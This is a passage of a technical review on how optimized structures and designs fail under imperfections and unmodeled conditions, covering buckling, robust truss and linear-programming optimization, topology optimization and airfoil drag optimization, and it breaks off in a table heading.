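An initial bow of 0.01 then reduces the strength by about 13 percent. For small imperfections, the loss is now proportional to the square root of the imperfection, so a bow one tenth as large still reduces the strength by about 4 percent.

### Thompson and Hunt's thesis and the reply to it

The British engineer J. M. T. Thompson drew a general warning from results like these in *Optimization as a Generator of Structural Instability* (1972). He and Giles Hunt developed the warning in *Dangers of Structural Optimization* (1974). They argued that optimization brings buckling loads together and that coinciding modes produce unstable failure, so a more thoroughly optimized structure tends to fail more violently and be more sensitive to imperfections. In the extreme case, the optimum's calculated advantage may exist only for a perfect structure, which nobody can build.

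The thesis makes one claim about how a structure fails and another about how much it can carry, and one can be true without the other. An optimum may lose more strength to imperfections than its competitors and still be stronger than they are. Byskov makes this point about a truss column, a long column built from slender bars. The best design appears to be one in which the whole column and its individual bars buckle at the same load. Interaction between the two kinds of buckling may reduce this design's advantage, but Byskov adds that the "naive" design may still be the best.

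The two-mode equations can illustrate the argument. Slender bars have almost no reserve after buckling, so let k be zero. Suppose also that raising one buckling load lowers the other by the same amount, so L and G always add up to 2. An initial bow of 0.01 then gives the following results.

| Local buckling load | Overall buckling load | Strength if perfect | Strength with the bow |
|---|---|---|---|
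| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

The design with equal buckling loads is still the strongest of the three, although it loses about 13 percent of its strength and the others lose 6 to 8 percent. The best design in this model has buckling loads less than 2 percent apart and is only negligibly stronger than the design with equal loads. All of these designs fail by an unstable drop in load, so strength alone is not a full measure of the danger.

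The comparison changes when the local parts can carry more load after buckling. A designer can then let the skin ripple early, keep the overall buckling load well above that point, and use the skin's remaining capacity. Byskov reports that a model column by the Dutch engineer van der Neut may be sensitive to imperfections, neutral or insensitive, depending on the ratio of its local and overall buckling loads. The column consists of two thin plates with just enough material between them to hold them together.

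Researchers have also overestimated the effect. In the early 1970s, the Danish engineer Viggo Tvergaard calculated that mode interaction would weaken wide stiffened panels. Byskov writes that Srinivasan Sridharan later found Tvergaard had overestimated the weakening of one panel, mainly because he had left a stabilizing term out of the energy. That term corresponds to k in the equations above. Without it, the panel in the example would be unstable at every spacing instead of only when G is below 1.5. Early analyses of truss columns also exaggerated the interaction, because they ignored that the long bars continue from one section of the column to the next.

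The danger also depends on which variables the designer can change. Kouhia and colleagues considered a square column, fixed at its base and loaded from above. The designer chooses the column's width and yield strength, and the cost is proportional to the volume times the yield strength. The naive optimum makes the buckling load and the load at which the column would yield in pure compression both equal to the design load. After it buckles, this column carries less load because it yields, whereas a purely elastic column would carry slightly more.

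In this column, more slender optima are more sensitive. For a column at its naive optimum that leans by one millimeter per meter of height before loading, the simpler of the paper's equilibrium equations gives a loss of about 14 percent if the column is 10 times as long as it is wide, and 20 percent if it is 20 times as long. Kouhia and colleagues also derive an approximate formula with Koiter's 2/3 power, which is accurate only for very small tilts. A shortened version in the paper omits a cube root and greatly exaggerates the difference between the two columns. When Kouhia and colleagues minimized sensitivity as well as cost, the best design used the weakest material allowed and the thickest column. This agrees with Thompson and Hunt about the naive optimum, but it also shows that an optimizer can find a less sensitive design if sensitivity is part of the objective.

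### Tests of optimized panels

Butler, Lillico and colleagues (2001), in *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, compressed five aluminum panels of three shapes until they collapsed. VICONOPT, a program that calculates buckling loads but does not model behavior after buckling, had optimized the designs. Every panel showed significant interaction between buckling modes when it failed. Butler and colleagues highlight a "violently unstable and unpredictable" failure in which the whole panel and its stiffeners buckled together. This failure could occur even when earlier rippling of the skin had pushed the panel in the opposite direction.

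Hunt, a co-author of this study, also worked with Lillico, Butler and colleagues on *Optimum Design and Testing of a Post-Buckled Stiffened Panel*, which tried to avoid the problem. Lillico and colleagues note that ordinary optimization against buckling typically gives almost equal local and overall buckling loads. In an adapted version of the program, they instead assumed that the skin would ripple at 60 percent of the design load and then keep half its stiffness. They also included an initial bow of 1/500 of the panel's length, about a millimeter, in either direction. The panel was to carry 69 kilonewtons (kN) with as little mass as possible.

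They built and tested four specimens of the resulting design. A bow is in the weaker direction if it adds compression to the skin.

| Specimen | Direction of initial bow | Failure load | Above the design load | Final failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Weaker | 72.0 kN | 4% | Local buckle at the edge |
| B | Weaker | 71.6 kN | 4% | Local buckle at the edge |
| C | Weaker | 74.0 kN | 7% | Skin and overall modes together |
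| D | Stronger | 77.0 kN | 12% | Skin and overall modes together |

All four specimens exceeded the design load, and none lost all its strength when it failed. The drop in load at failure ranged from 14 percent in specimen A to 68 percent in specimen D, which had the highest failure load.

A detailed computer model that included the yielding of the aluminum had predicted that a panel with a bow of 1/500 in the weaker direction would fail at 65.4 kN, slightly below the design load, and that a perfect panel would fail at 70.8 kN. The three specimens with a bow in the weaker direction all carried more than 70.8 kN, so the model somewhat underestimated their strength.

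The practical requirements conflicted, so no design could satisfy all of them, and the program's result depended on the starting point. Some starting points led to panels that fell well short of the design load. Lillico and colleagues made several runs and used their judgment to choose the successful design from the results.

The nine panel tests show that optimized structures can fail through mode interaction and that a design that allows for an imperfection can reach its intended load, but nine panels are too few to show how often either happens. If half of all panels built to the Lillico design fell short of 69 kN, four successes in a row would still occur about 6 percent of the time. Neither study compared its panels with unoptimized panels of the same weight, which would directly test whether optimization makes failure more violent. The panels also came from closely related research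 groups that used the same design program.

### The collapse of the Bucharest dome

Some writers on imperfection sensitivity cite an exhibition dome in Bucharest as a real-world example. Papadopoulos and LoRicco (2006), in *Symmetry-Adapted Computation*, describe it as a "daringly light" lattice of steel tubes, 93 meters across. It collapsed in 1963, 17 months after completion, under about 200 tons of snow that had gathered along five lines running out from the center. That weight was 30 percent of the uneven snow load its designers had planned for.

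Peek and Triantafyllidis put the failure load at about 40 percent of the theoretical buckling load of a perfect dome. In *Membrane Forces and Buckling in Reticulated Shells*, Wright (1965) calculated a buckling load within 10 percent of the actual load at failure and only about a fifth of what the designers had expected. Together, these figures suggest that the designers' estimate was about twice the theoretical load of a perfect dome. A large part of the shortfall would then have come from the designers' calculation rather than from imperfections in the finished dome.

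The designers had no computer program that could analyze the lattice, so in their calculations they replaced it with a continuous shell containing the same amount of steel, which would have been only about three millimeters thick. The investigators of the collapse thought the uneven load was responsible. In a preliminary computer analysis, Papadopoulos and LoRicco found that a small imperfection of one particular shape would probably reduce the greatest load the dome could carry from about 3.1 times its own weight to about twice its weight. The dome fell at about 1.5 times its own weight. Their analysis did not yet include uneven snow, and they considered some of the results questionable.

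The dome is therefore good evidence that a light lattice can fail far below its calculated load. It is weaker evidence about optimization, because nobody describes it as the product of an optimizer, and either the uneven snow or the designers' model could explain the failure without coinciding modes.

### Cylinder tests and knockdown factors

Engineers have far more test results for thin cylinders, which form the bodies of rockets. When researchers began compressing such cylinders in the late 1920s and 1930s, some buckled at only 10 percent of the theoretical load, according to NASA's *Buckling of Thin-Walled Circular Cylinders* (2020). Results also varied widely between nominally identical cylinders tested by the same researcher.

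Theodore von Kármán and Hsue-shen Tsien made the first major advance toward explaining why cylinders buckle early. They showed that a cylinder has buckled shapes in equilibrium at loads well below its theoretical buckling load. A small dent can push the cylinder into one of these shapes before it reaches that load. In 1950 Donnell and Wan added initial imperfections to the calculation and found that the peak load fell sharply as the imperfections grew. With large enough imperfections, the load rose steadily without a peak. Koiter proved rigorously that cylinders are extremely sensitive to imperfections.

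Thin cylinders have many buckling modes at almost the same load, which is one reason for their sensitivity. These modes lie close together because of the cylinder's geometry, even if no one has optimized the design. Byskov excludes long cylinders and spheres from the definition of mode interaction for this reason. The cylinder tests therefore show how much coinciding modes can reduce strength, but not how often optimization makes modes coincide.

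Sensitivity to imperfections does not always increase with efficiency. NASA reports that stiffened cylinders generally have higher buckling loads than plain ones of the same mass and are less sensitive to imperfections. Among stiffened cylinders, however, lengthwise stiffeners can give a higher theoretical load than rings around the circumference while making the cylinder more sensitive.

Because theory alone was unreliable, engineers began multiplying the theoretical buckling load by a knockdown factor to get a load they could safely use. With a factor of 0.6, they treat a cylinder with a theoretical buckling load of 1,000 kN as having a strength of 600 kN. Researchers chose the factors so that the reduced loads would lie below the existing test data. Unlike a general safety factor, a knockdown factor corrects for a known difference between theory and tests.

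NASA first published its guidance on cylinders in 1965 and revised it in 1968 and 2020. The 2020 revision, a guideline rather than a requirement, states that the old factors can be overly conservative for modern structures because they are based on cylinders made and tested with outdated methods. Computer models generally predict the buckling load to within about 5 percent when engineers carefully measure the cylinder's shape, how its ends are held and how the load is distributed. NASA based new factors partly on tests of eight reduced-scale and two full-scale metal cylinders, and the work has influenced the design of the Space Launch System, its rocket for deep-space missions.

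The choice of factor affects weight. Schultz, an engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center, optimized several composite shells with factors from 0.6 to 0.9. Over that range, the mass per unit area varied by 6 to 20 percent, depending on the shell.

### Including the imperfection in the design problem

A knockdown factor reduces the calculated strength of a shell to account for an imperfection, but doesn't show which parts the imperfection will affect. An engineer can instead specify the imperfection and optimize the design with it included. Bushnell compared the two approaches for a cylinder with stiffeners along its length and around its circumference. Optimizing the cylinder as a perfect shell produced a design that weighed 31.81 pounds and had almost no margin against overall buckling. Bushnell notes that this design is impractical because nobody can make a perfect structure.

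With an imperfection in the shape of the overall buckling mode, the optimum weighed between 39.40 and 41.89 pounds, depending on how cautious the other assumptions were. The overall buckling load of these designs was no longer close to the design load, and in one design it was about twice as high, although such a margin was not required. According to the equation x = se/(1 − s), the shell's bending grows rapidly as the load approaches the overall buckling load. This bending overloads the skin and stiffeners, and the optimizer added the margin because that was the lightest way to protect them.

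The optimizer therefore separated the overall and local buckling loads once the problem included imperfections. This qualifies Thompson and Hunt's thesis, whose warning applies most directly to optimization that assumes a perfect structure. In detailed computer models that included imperfections, the four designs collapsed elastically at 4 to 13 percent above the design load. Bushnell did not report physical tests of them.

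Bushnell also tried the common alternative of treating the shell as perfect and doubling the load, equivalent to a knockdown factor of 0.5. The resulting shell weighed 46.83 pounds, 12 to 19 percent more than the designs with a specified imperfection. Much of the extra weight strengthened parts that did not need it.

Choosing the right imperfection is difficult. Bushnell found that the overall buckling mode was the most harmful shape for the cylinder, as long as the program made imperfections with shorter waves proportionally smaller. When the program used the same imperfection size for every wavelength, the optimum weighed 56.28 pounds, 77 percent more than the perfect shell. Bushnell considered this design too conservative because inspectors could probably detect such an imperfection.

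Other shells may have quite different imperfections. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Buckling strength sensitivity for thin-walled tubes with complex imperfections*, discuss the steel towers of wind turbines, where welding one section to the next can leave a shallow depression around the tower. They note that imperfections shaped like the modes with the lowest buckling loads are often not the most harmful once a calculation includes the yielding of the steel. NASA describes surveys of full-size cylinders in which each manufacturing method left a characteristic pattern. For example, a cylinder made from curved panels tends to have as many waves around its circumference as it has panels. An engineer who has such measurements can give the optimizer a realistic imperfection, but for a new type of structure or manufacturing method, someone has to build and measure a few examples first.

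## Computer experiments with loads and data that were not specified

Laboratory tests of optimized panels are expensive, and those by Butler, Lillico and their colleagues did not include ordinary panels of the same weight for comparison. On a computer, a researcher can slightly change the load, the material or the numbers in the problem and calculate how much performance an optimized design loses. The same change can then be applied to a design that allowed for disturbances from the start. Such experiments show that some optimized designs fail under tiny changes, and that preventing this often, but not always, requires little sacrifice in performance.

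### How the truss problem works

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1997), in *Robust Truss Topology Design via Semidefinite Programming*, ran some of the clearest experiments of this kind on trusses, which are frames of thin elastic bars that meet at joints called nodes. The designer chooses where the nodes go and which ones the supports hold in place, then draws every bar that might be useful. The optimizer divides a fixed volume of material among these bars. A bar that gets no material disappears, so this is a topology optimization problem.

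Let tᵢ be the volume of bar i and V the total volume. The volumes cannot be negative, and they add up to V. A load f is a list of the forces on all the free nodes. Under this load, the nodes move by distances x until the bars push back equally hard:

A(t)x = f

The stiffness matrix A(t) is a sum of one term per bar, each proportional to the bar's volume. The compliance, f·x, is force times movement, summed over the nodes. The stored energy is half the compliance, but the factor makes no difference when comparing designs. Doubling the load doubles the movement and so quadruples the compliance. If no movement of the nodes balances the load, the truss cannot carry it, and Ben-Tal and Nemirovski set the compliance to infinity.

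The usual problem is to minimize compliance under one load, or the worst compliance under a list of perhaps three to five loads.

### An optimum that is a mechanism

The smallest example has six nodes in two rows of three. Supports hold one end of each row. The load pushes on the other four nodes equally hard, two of them horizontally and two vertically. The optimum has five bars and a compliance of 16.000, the lowest possible for this load.

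This truss would not stand up in practice. At the free end of one row, a single horizontal bar connects the last node to the rest. The specified load pushes that node straight along the bar, so the bar resists it well. But the bar can turn about its other end, so even an arbitrarily small vertical force on the node meets no resistance, and the compliance is infinite.

The problem goes beyond this one bar. Each of the four free nodes can move horizontally and vertically, so the truss has eight independent motions. Each bar can prevent at most one of them, so five bars leave at least three free. The specified load does not push the truss in any of these free directions, so the compliance under that load does not reveal the problem.

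The designer left out the requirement that the truss resist other loads. A margin on the specified load would not have helped, because doubling the volume of every bar halves the compliance under that load but leaves the end bar just as free to turn.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then added this requirement in a general form. They minimized the worst compliance over a set containing the original load and small loads in every direction at the four free nodes, up to a tenth the size of the original. The new optimum has eight bars, three more than before and the fewest that can prevent eight motions. The three bars take up 1.27, 1.27 and 0.92 percent of the material, or about 3.5 percent together. The worst compliance over the whole set is 17.400, compared with infinity for the five-bar truss.

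Ben-Tal and Nemirovski report that the compliance under the original load rose by only 0.9 percent, to 16.148, but the bar volumes they list imply a larger increase. With eight bars and eight motions, the balance of forces alone determines the force in every bar. The three new bars carry nothing under the original load, so the five old bars carry the same forces as before. They do so with 3.5 percent less material, which raises the compliance by about 3.6 percent. Either increase is small for a change that turns a mechanism into a structure.

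### What the designer still had to choose

The designer had to choose a general class of small disturbances, but did not have to find the three unprotected motions or list a load for each. Given that class, the optimizer determined where the bars should go.

One choice is how the small loads combine with the main one. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski allowed every load of the form

a₀f + r(a₁e₁ + … + a₇e₇), with a₀² + a₁² + … + a₇² ≤ 1

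where f is the original load, e₁ to e₇ are the seven directions at right angles to it, and r is the size of the largest small load. These loads fill an ellipsoid, a stretched ball with one long axis and seven short ones. With this shape, the search for the worst of infinitely many loads becomes a type of problem that computers can solve efficiently. But the shape also leaves some loads out. When the main load is at full strength, a₀ is 1 and there is no room for any side load. At 90 percent of the main load, the side loads can reach only 44 percent of their greatest size.

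The designer also has to decide where the small loads may act. If the set of loads includes a force at some node, the truss must extend to that node to resist it. Applying small loads at every point of a large grid would make the truss support points that it does not need. To avoid this, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski suggest either applying small loads only where the specified loads act, or finding the ordinary optimum first and then strengthening it using the nodes it already has.

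They tried the latter approach on a cantilever, a truss that sticks out from a wall. Its 81 nodes formed a square grid with one side fixed to the wall, and a single force pulled down on the middle of the opposite side. The optimizer could choose from 2,040 bars. The optimum's compliance under this force was scaled to 1, but a force only 0.5 percent as large, applied at a badly placed node, gave a compliance of more than 8.4. Since compliance is force times movement, that node would move about 1,700 times as far as the end of the cantilever does under the full load.

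To correct the design, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski kept the optimum's 12 nodes and considered all 66 possible bars between them. They then optimized again with small loads of up to 10 percent of the main load. The compliance under the original force rose by 0.24 percent, and the worst compliance over the whole set of loads was 1.03.

### When protection becomes expensive

A third group of trusses shows that the penalty depends heavily on the class of loads. Each truss was a pyramid with its top cut off, with three, four or five fixed corners at the base and the same number of free corners at the top. Nearly horizontal forces at the top corners twisted the structure. These forces acted either together as a single load or one at a time, which gave as many load cases as top corners.

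Ben-Tal and Nemirovski optimized each pyramid twice, once for the specified loads only and once for a set that included side loads of up to 30 percent. The table gives compliance as a multiple of the ordinary optimum's compliance under its specified loads.

| Top corners and loading | Worst compliance of ordinary optimum | Worst compliance of robust optimum | Extra compliance of robust optimum under specified loads |
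|---|---|---|---|
| 3, forces together | 67.8 | 1.003 | 0.3% |
| 4, forces together | 109.9 | 1.003 | 0.3% |
| 5, forces together | 24.6 | 1.002 | 0.2% |
| 3, forces separate | 1.27 | 1.09 | 9% |
| 4, forces separate | 37.7 | 1.29 | 29% |
| 5, forces separate | 1.69 | 1.56 | 56% |

When the forces act together, protection takes very little extra material. The horizontal bars around the top do very little to resist a pure twist, so they are extremely thin in the ordinary optimum. In the three-cornered pyramid, they have 0.0012 percent of the material in the ordinary optimum and about 0.1 percent, roughly 80 times as much, in the robust optimum.

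When the forces act separately, reducing the worst case adds much more compliance under the specified loads, and the benefit varies. With four corners, compliance under the specified loads rises by 29 percent, and the worst case falls from 37.7 to 1.29. With five corners, it rises by 56 percent, and the worst case falls by only 8 percent. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski found it difficult to say which kind of design was better here.

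The large penalty for robustness comes mainly from combinations of the specified forces. With several load cases, the ellipsoid also contains these forces combined at full size, such as all of them acting together, although the original problem applied them one at a time. The robust designs therefore had to withstand these combinations as well as small disturbances. For the ordinary three-cornered pyramid, the worst compliance was the same whether the side loads could reach 10 or 30 percent of the main load, so a combination of main forces must have caused it.

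As a compromise, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski propose minimizing the compliance under the specified loads while allowing the worst-case compliance to be, for example, 10 percent above its lowest achievable value. This gives up a little protection and may recover much of the lost stiffness.

### Small errors in the data of linear programs

The numbers in an optimization problem can be slightly wrong even if the list of requirements is complete. In *Robust linear Optimization*, a section of a software manual, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give the example of a company that makes a drug from an active agent, which it can extract from either of two raw materials. The agent costs 0.05 percent less from one of them, so the optimal plan uses only that material and has a predicted profit of $8,820. However, the amount of agent in the cheaper material varies by 2 percent in either direction, compared with 0.5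 percent in the other.

If the cheaper material contains 2 percent less agent than expected, the company makes 2 percent less of the drug. Its costs hardly change, so its profit falls by about a fifth. A plan that allows for the variation uses the steadier material and guarantees a profit of $8,295. This is 6 percent less than the original plan's projected profit, but more than the original plan would earn on average if batches high and low in agent were equally likely.

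In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) looked for the same weakness in 90 problems from NETLIB, a well-known collection of linear programs, whose functions are all straight lines. *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002) explains how they chose which numbers to change. They treated coefficients such as 8.598819 as uncertain because these probably come from measurements or estimates. They treated simple fractions and all coefficients in equality constraints as exact.

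They then changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01 percent. In 13 of the 90 problems, the ordinary optimum could violate at least one constraint by more than 50 percent of its required value. In six of those 13, the violation exceeded 100 percent, according to *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009).

The software manual cites the same study but gives the count as 13 of 94. The study's own summary, the 2002 article and the 2009 book all give the total as 90, so 90 is better supported. The manual does not explain the difference, which changes the share of fragile problems by less than one percentage point.

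When Ben-Tal and colleagues required the constraints to hold for all errors of up to 0.1 percent, ten times the size of the changes in the test, the objective worsened by less than 1 percent in every NETLIB problem.

### Why a tiny error can cause a large violation

One of the fragile problems, PILOT4, has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Ben-Tal and colleagues print one of these constraints in full, together with the optimal values of its variables. The constraint requires a sum of many terms to be at least 23.387. At the optimum, one positive term contributes about 104,958 and seven negative terms contribute about −104,935. The terms add up to 23.387, so the constraint is active.

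The positive term has a coefficient of exactly 1, but the coefficients of the negative terms look like measurements. If all of them are 0.1 percent too small in magnitude, the negative terms actually add up to about −105,040. The sum then falls short by about 105, or 450 percent of the required value. (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski attribute this shortfall to errors of 0.01 percent, but the arithmetic agrees with the 0.1 percent in the later book.)

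Random errors are less harmful than the worst case, but still serious. When Ben-Tal and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of random errors of up to 0.1 percent, the constraint failed about half the time, as the rod with no margin did. In 18 percent of the draws, the shortfall was more than 150 percent of the required value.

Half the draws fail because the constraint is active, and the failures are so big because two large amounts cancel. This cancellation also helps explain why a relatively small reserve can protect the design. A reserve of 105 would cover every error of up to 0.1 percent. It is four and a half times the required value, but only a thousandth of the amounts that pass through the constraint.

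An antenna in the 2002 article has the same weakness, but protecting it sacrifices more performance. The antenna combines signals from 40 rings, and the optimizer chooses each signal's weight. The combined signal must be close to 1 in a narrow range of directions and as weak as possible in most others. With exact weights, the optimal design has an unwanted signal of at most 0.018. With random errors of up to 0.1 percent in the weights, the unwanted signal reached between 97 and 536 in 100 trials. Errors this small can have that effect only if the contributions of the 40 rings add up to at least 536,000 before they cancel.

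A robust version of the antenna had an unwanted signal of 0.065, which stayed below 0.066 with the same errors. This is more than three times the level calculated for the ordinary optimum, but thousands of times lower than the level the ordinary design would produce in practice. Comparing the robust design with the calculated level is therefore misleading, because the ordinary design could never achieve it.

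### Recent experiments with loads, materials and shapes

Trusses and linear programs are simple enough to analyze almost completely. More recent studies apply the same kind of test to topology optimization of solid parts.

*Finite Strain Robust Topology Optimization Considering Multiple Uncertainties* (Feng, Zhang and Khandelwal, 2025) studies soft, rubbery structures that bend a long way under load. It compares ordinary optimized designs with designs that minimize a combination of the average compliance and its variation. The load, the stiffness of the material and the position of the structure's edges are uncertain.

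Their clearest result concerns a column with pinned ends, for which the ordinary optimum is a single straight bar along the line of the load. The bar was meant to carry 1,500 newtons, but a separate stability calculation showed that it would buckle at about 730. Every robust design stayed stable up to the full load, although none of the problems included a buckling requirement.

As in Koiter's theory, a perfect column can stay straight in the calculation even after it has become unstable, so its compliance stays low. When the material is slightly softer on one side, the column bows and its compliance rises sharply. The random variation in stiffness therefore made the optimization account for buckling, which the original requirements had omitted, and this led to a different layout. An explicit limit on buckling could have had the same effect, but the designer would have had to think of including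 it.

Feng and colleagues also squeezed a square block from above and added a small sideways force. The ordinary optimum deformed much more than the robust designs. Designs that allowed for larger sideways forces were less sensitive to them, but less stiff under the intended load.

The protection depended partly on the type of disturbance. A block designed for uncertain loads, materials and edges together was less sensitive to changes in material and edges than one designed for uncertain loads alone. The robust designs were less sensitive than the ordinary one to lopsided changes in stiffness, but just as sensitive when the stiffness changed in the same way on both sides of the block. This is probably because a symmetrical change makes the block softer or stiffer without making it lean, so a different layout cannot do much about it.

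*Sensitivity Hot Spot Penalization* (Wang, Aage and Sigmund, August 2026) studied small errors in the amount of material. The method starts from the sensitivity ψ, which a topology optimizer already calculates. For each element, ψ measures how much the performance changes when a little material is added or removed. A hot spot is a place where ψ is very large.

Suppose an opponent may remove material equal to a fraction κ of the area in which the program can build. To do the most damage, the opponent should take it from the most sensitive place. For small changes, the loss is approximately κ times the largest sensitivity, so the designer can minimize

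Φ + κ max|ψ|

where Φ is the compliance under the specified load. Wang and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth approximation that an optimizer can handle more easily.

One test structure was an L-shaped beam with a sharp inward corner, the feature that Rozvany warned about. The ordinary optimum had a compliance of 0.0208 and a largest sensitivity of 4.24. The new method raised the compliance to 0.0214, about 3 percent, and reduced the largest sensitivity to 0.90. By the formula, removing 0.05 percent of the area from the most sensitive place would raise the compliance by about 10 percent in the ordinary design and 2 percent in the new one. These estimates are rough because the most sensitive place may contain less material than that.

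Wang and colleagues therefore also simulated removing the material from the L-shaped beam and from an inverter, a flexible one-piece mechanism that turns a push into a pull. They removed elements in order of sensitivity, starting with the most sensitive, until they reached the permitted amount. The new designs lost less performance than the ordinary ones in every test. The loss also stayed below the formula's prediction as long as the amount removed was no greater than the designs had allowed for.

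The price under the specified loads varied considerably between structures.

| Structure | Performance given up | Reduction in greatest sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| L-shaped beam, flat | 3% more compliance | 4.7 times lower |
| L-shaped beam, three-dimensional | 9% more compliance | 11 times lower |
| Bridge with five load cases | 10% more compliance | 6.7 times lower |
| Metal bracket with four load cases | 13% more compliance | 7.3 times lower |
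| Porous model of a molar tooth | 4% more compliance | 4.0 times lower |
| Flexible gripper | 22% less movement | 5.3 times lower |

These results cannot be used to rank the structures, because the strength of the penalty also differed. The gripper may have lost so much performance because its fragile hinges were useful, whereas the hinge in the six-node truss contributed nothing to its performance. The ordinary gripper bends at very thin connections that act as hinges. They give it a large range of movement, but losing a little material there can ruin it. The new design spreads the bending over thicker regions and moves less.

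The best method can depend on the type of disturbance. Wang and colleagues note that an earlier study of flexible mechanisms compared hot-spot designs with designs optimized for a cutting process that removes too much or too little material along every edge. Under that error, the hot-spot designs were much more robust than ordinary optima but somewhat worse than the designs optimized for it.

Another recent study, *Topology optimization of nonlinear forced response curves via reduction on spectral submanifolds* (2025), found less sensitivity in tiny vibrating devices, although it tested something different. When the researchers reduced the material's stiffness by 5 percent and ran the optimization again, the layouts differed only in local details. This shows that the best layout depends little on the material's exact stiffness. To show that the original layout tolerates softer material, they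 would have had to test that same layout at the lower stiffness.

### What these simulations can show about built parts

Simulations are most reliable for comparing designs. When two designs use the same amount of material and undergo the same disturbance, an error in the model often affects both, so the difference between them is more trustworthy than either result alone. A simulation can also prove that a modeled design has a weakness. For example, the free motions of the six-node truss follow from its geometry and do not depend on the exact strength of the bars.

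The sizes of the failures are less reliable. The truss equations are accurate only for small node movements, so they don't apply when a node moves 1,700 times as far as expected. Real joints also have friction and some resistance to turning, so a built version of the six-node truss would probably sag or swing under a small vertical force instead of offering no resistance.

The models can also make the remedies look too good. The truss calculations, like Michell's formula, leave out buckling and treat a bar as equally stiff in tension and compression, however thin it is. The robust pyramids rely on top bars that together contain only a tenth of a percent of the material, and bars that thin might buckle as soon as a side load compressed them. An engineer who built such a truss would need thicker braces or a second set in the opposite direction, so the real penalty would be higher than 0.3 percent.

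Most of the comparisons also favor the robust designs, because the researchers tested them against the kind of disturbance they had optimized for. Feng and colleagues varied the stiffness in patterns taken from their own model of the uncertainty, and Wang and colleagues removed material according to the same sensitivities that their method reduces. These are fair tests of whether the methods work as intended, but they give little evidence about disturbances left out of the optimization. The pinned column is a partial exception, because the stability calculation tested a requirement that was not in the optimization problem.

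Checking a design with a different model can catch some errors, including those that an optimizer has exploited. Wang and colleagues redrew their flat designs with smooth edges and analyzed them again on a new mesh. The compliance of the L-shaped beam changed by less than 3 percent and the movement of the inverter by less than 1 percent. The highest stresses changed more and were consistently lower on the new mesh, so the original values for stress were less reliable than those for overall stiffness.

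A second mesh cannot show how a workshop's errors are distributed. Wang and colleagues removed material from the worst possible places, which gives a useful upper estimate of the damage but not the loss in a typical part. To estimate the typical loss, an engineer would have to measure a batch of finished parts, put the measured shapes into the model, and load some of the parts in directions the original problem left out.

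## Computer experiments in which the optimizer exploited the model

The fragile trusses and antenna failed under conditions that their optimization problems left out, but the calculations were correct for the conditions they covered. An optimizer can also exploit errors in the calculations themselves. Engineering models are more accurate for some designs than for others, and a search for the best calculated result tends to favor designs whose performance the model overestimates.

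### Airfoils with a bump for each flight condition

Drela (1998), in *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, tried to improve an airfoil (the cross-section of a wing) that he had designed by traditional methods in 1987 for the human-powered aircraft Daedalus. The optimizer could add smooth waves of different lengths to the surface, and the height of each wave was a design variable. The objective was to minimize drag at a single lift coefficient, 1.25. (The lift coefficient measures lift relative to the wing's size and the pressure of the oncoming air.) Drela needed several attempts to find suitable constraints on the thickness, the edge angles and the wing's tendency to pitch.

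With 40 free variables, the calculated drag fell by 13 percent according to Drela's text, or 16 percent according to the drag values printed with it. As the number of variables rose from 5 to 40, the calculated result improved, but the new airfoil became worse for practical purposes because the range of lift over which it outperformed the original shrank almost to nothing.

The cause was a small bump that the optimizer added to the wing. On a slow wing, the smooth layer of air near the surface can separate, become turbulent and reattach farther back, enclosing a pocket called a separation bubble. The mixing as the air reattaches causes drag. The bump filled the bubble, but the bubble moves when the lift changes. At lower lift, the air separates from the bump itself and forms a bigger bubble than it would on a smooth wing. At higher lift, the air becomes turbulent ahead of the bump, friction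 rises rapidly and the wing soon stalls.

Drela next minimized a weighted average of the drag at two lift coefficients, 1.0 and 1.5, the ends of the expected range. The new airfoil had two bumps and was still worse in practice than the original. Optimizing for six conditions produced an airfoil with six bumps, with low drag at each condition and higher drag in between. This airfoil was slightly better than the original over the lower part of the range, but its curves would have been difficult to build with the light structure of a human-powered aircraft.

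Something similar happened at Mach 0.74, or 74 percent of the speed of sound. At that speed, a standard airfoil called RAE-2822 has a shock wave on its upper surface, which causes drag. Optimizing for this speed alone removed the shock and cut the drag coefficient by 37 percent, from 0.0178 to 0.0112. But drag rose considerably at lower speeds, and a strong shock formed at higher ones. When Drela optimized for four speeds between Mach 0.68 and 0.76, the result looked like an attractive improvement on the original, although it still had a slight bump at each of the four shock positions.

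Drela blamed the formulation of the problem, since the program had correctly solved what it was given. The case is partly one of a missing requirement, because the designer left out the drag at other conditions, and partly one of a faulty model, because the average of a few samples poorly represented performance over the whole range.

### Why more variables call for more conditions

Drela suggested that the number of sampled conditions should grow in proportion to the number of design variables. More variables let the optimizer shape smaller features, which help over a narrower range of conditions, so the samples have to be closer together.

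Li, Huyse and Padula (2001), in *Robust Airfoil Optimization to Achieve Consistent Drag Reduction Over a Mach Range*, proved a version of this rule. Let D be the list of m design variables and f(D, M) the drag at Mach number M. If the designer samples r Mach numbers and gives each a fixed weight wᵢ, the optimum satisfies

Σ wᵢ ∇f(D, Mᵢ) = 0

The weighted drag gradients, ∇f, at the r sampled Mach numbers sum to zero, so they span at most r − 1 independent directions. If r is no larger than m, the number of design variables, the designer can therefore change the shape in at least one direction that has almost no effect on the drag at any sampled Mach number. The same change will usually raise or lower the drag noticeably at some other Mach number, so a small step one way or the other reduces the drag there and leaves it almost unchanged at the sampled Mach numbers. Ruling out such improvements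 takes at least m + 1 samples.

With 20 variables and four Mach numbers, at least 17 directions remain free, much as the six-node truss had too few bars to prevent all its motions. The proof shows only that drag at an unsampled condition could be lower, and that drag may already be acceptable.

An experiment in the same paper shows why this distinction matters. Li and colleagues started from a standard symmetrical airfoil with 20 variables and compared three methods, each using four Mach numbers between 0.7 and 0.8. The simplest kept the four Mach numbers fixed. The second, which Huyse had developed with a colleague, shifted them randomly at each step, so that a bump tuned to one of them would soon lose its advantage. The third, which was new, searched for steps that would reduce drag by about the same percentage at all four. The table gives the drag reduction relative to the starting airfoil,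 checked at 24 Mach numbers.

| Method | Smallest reduction | Average reduction |
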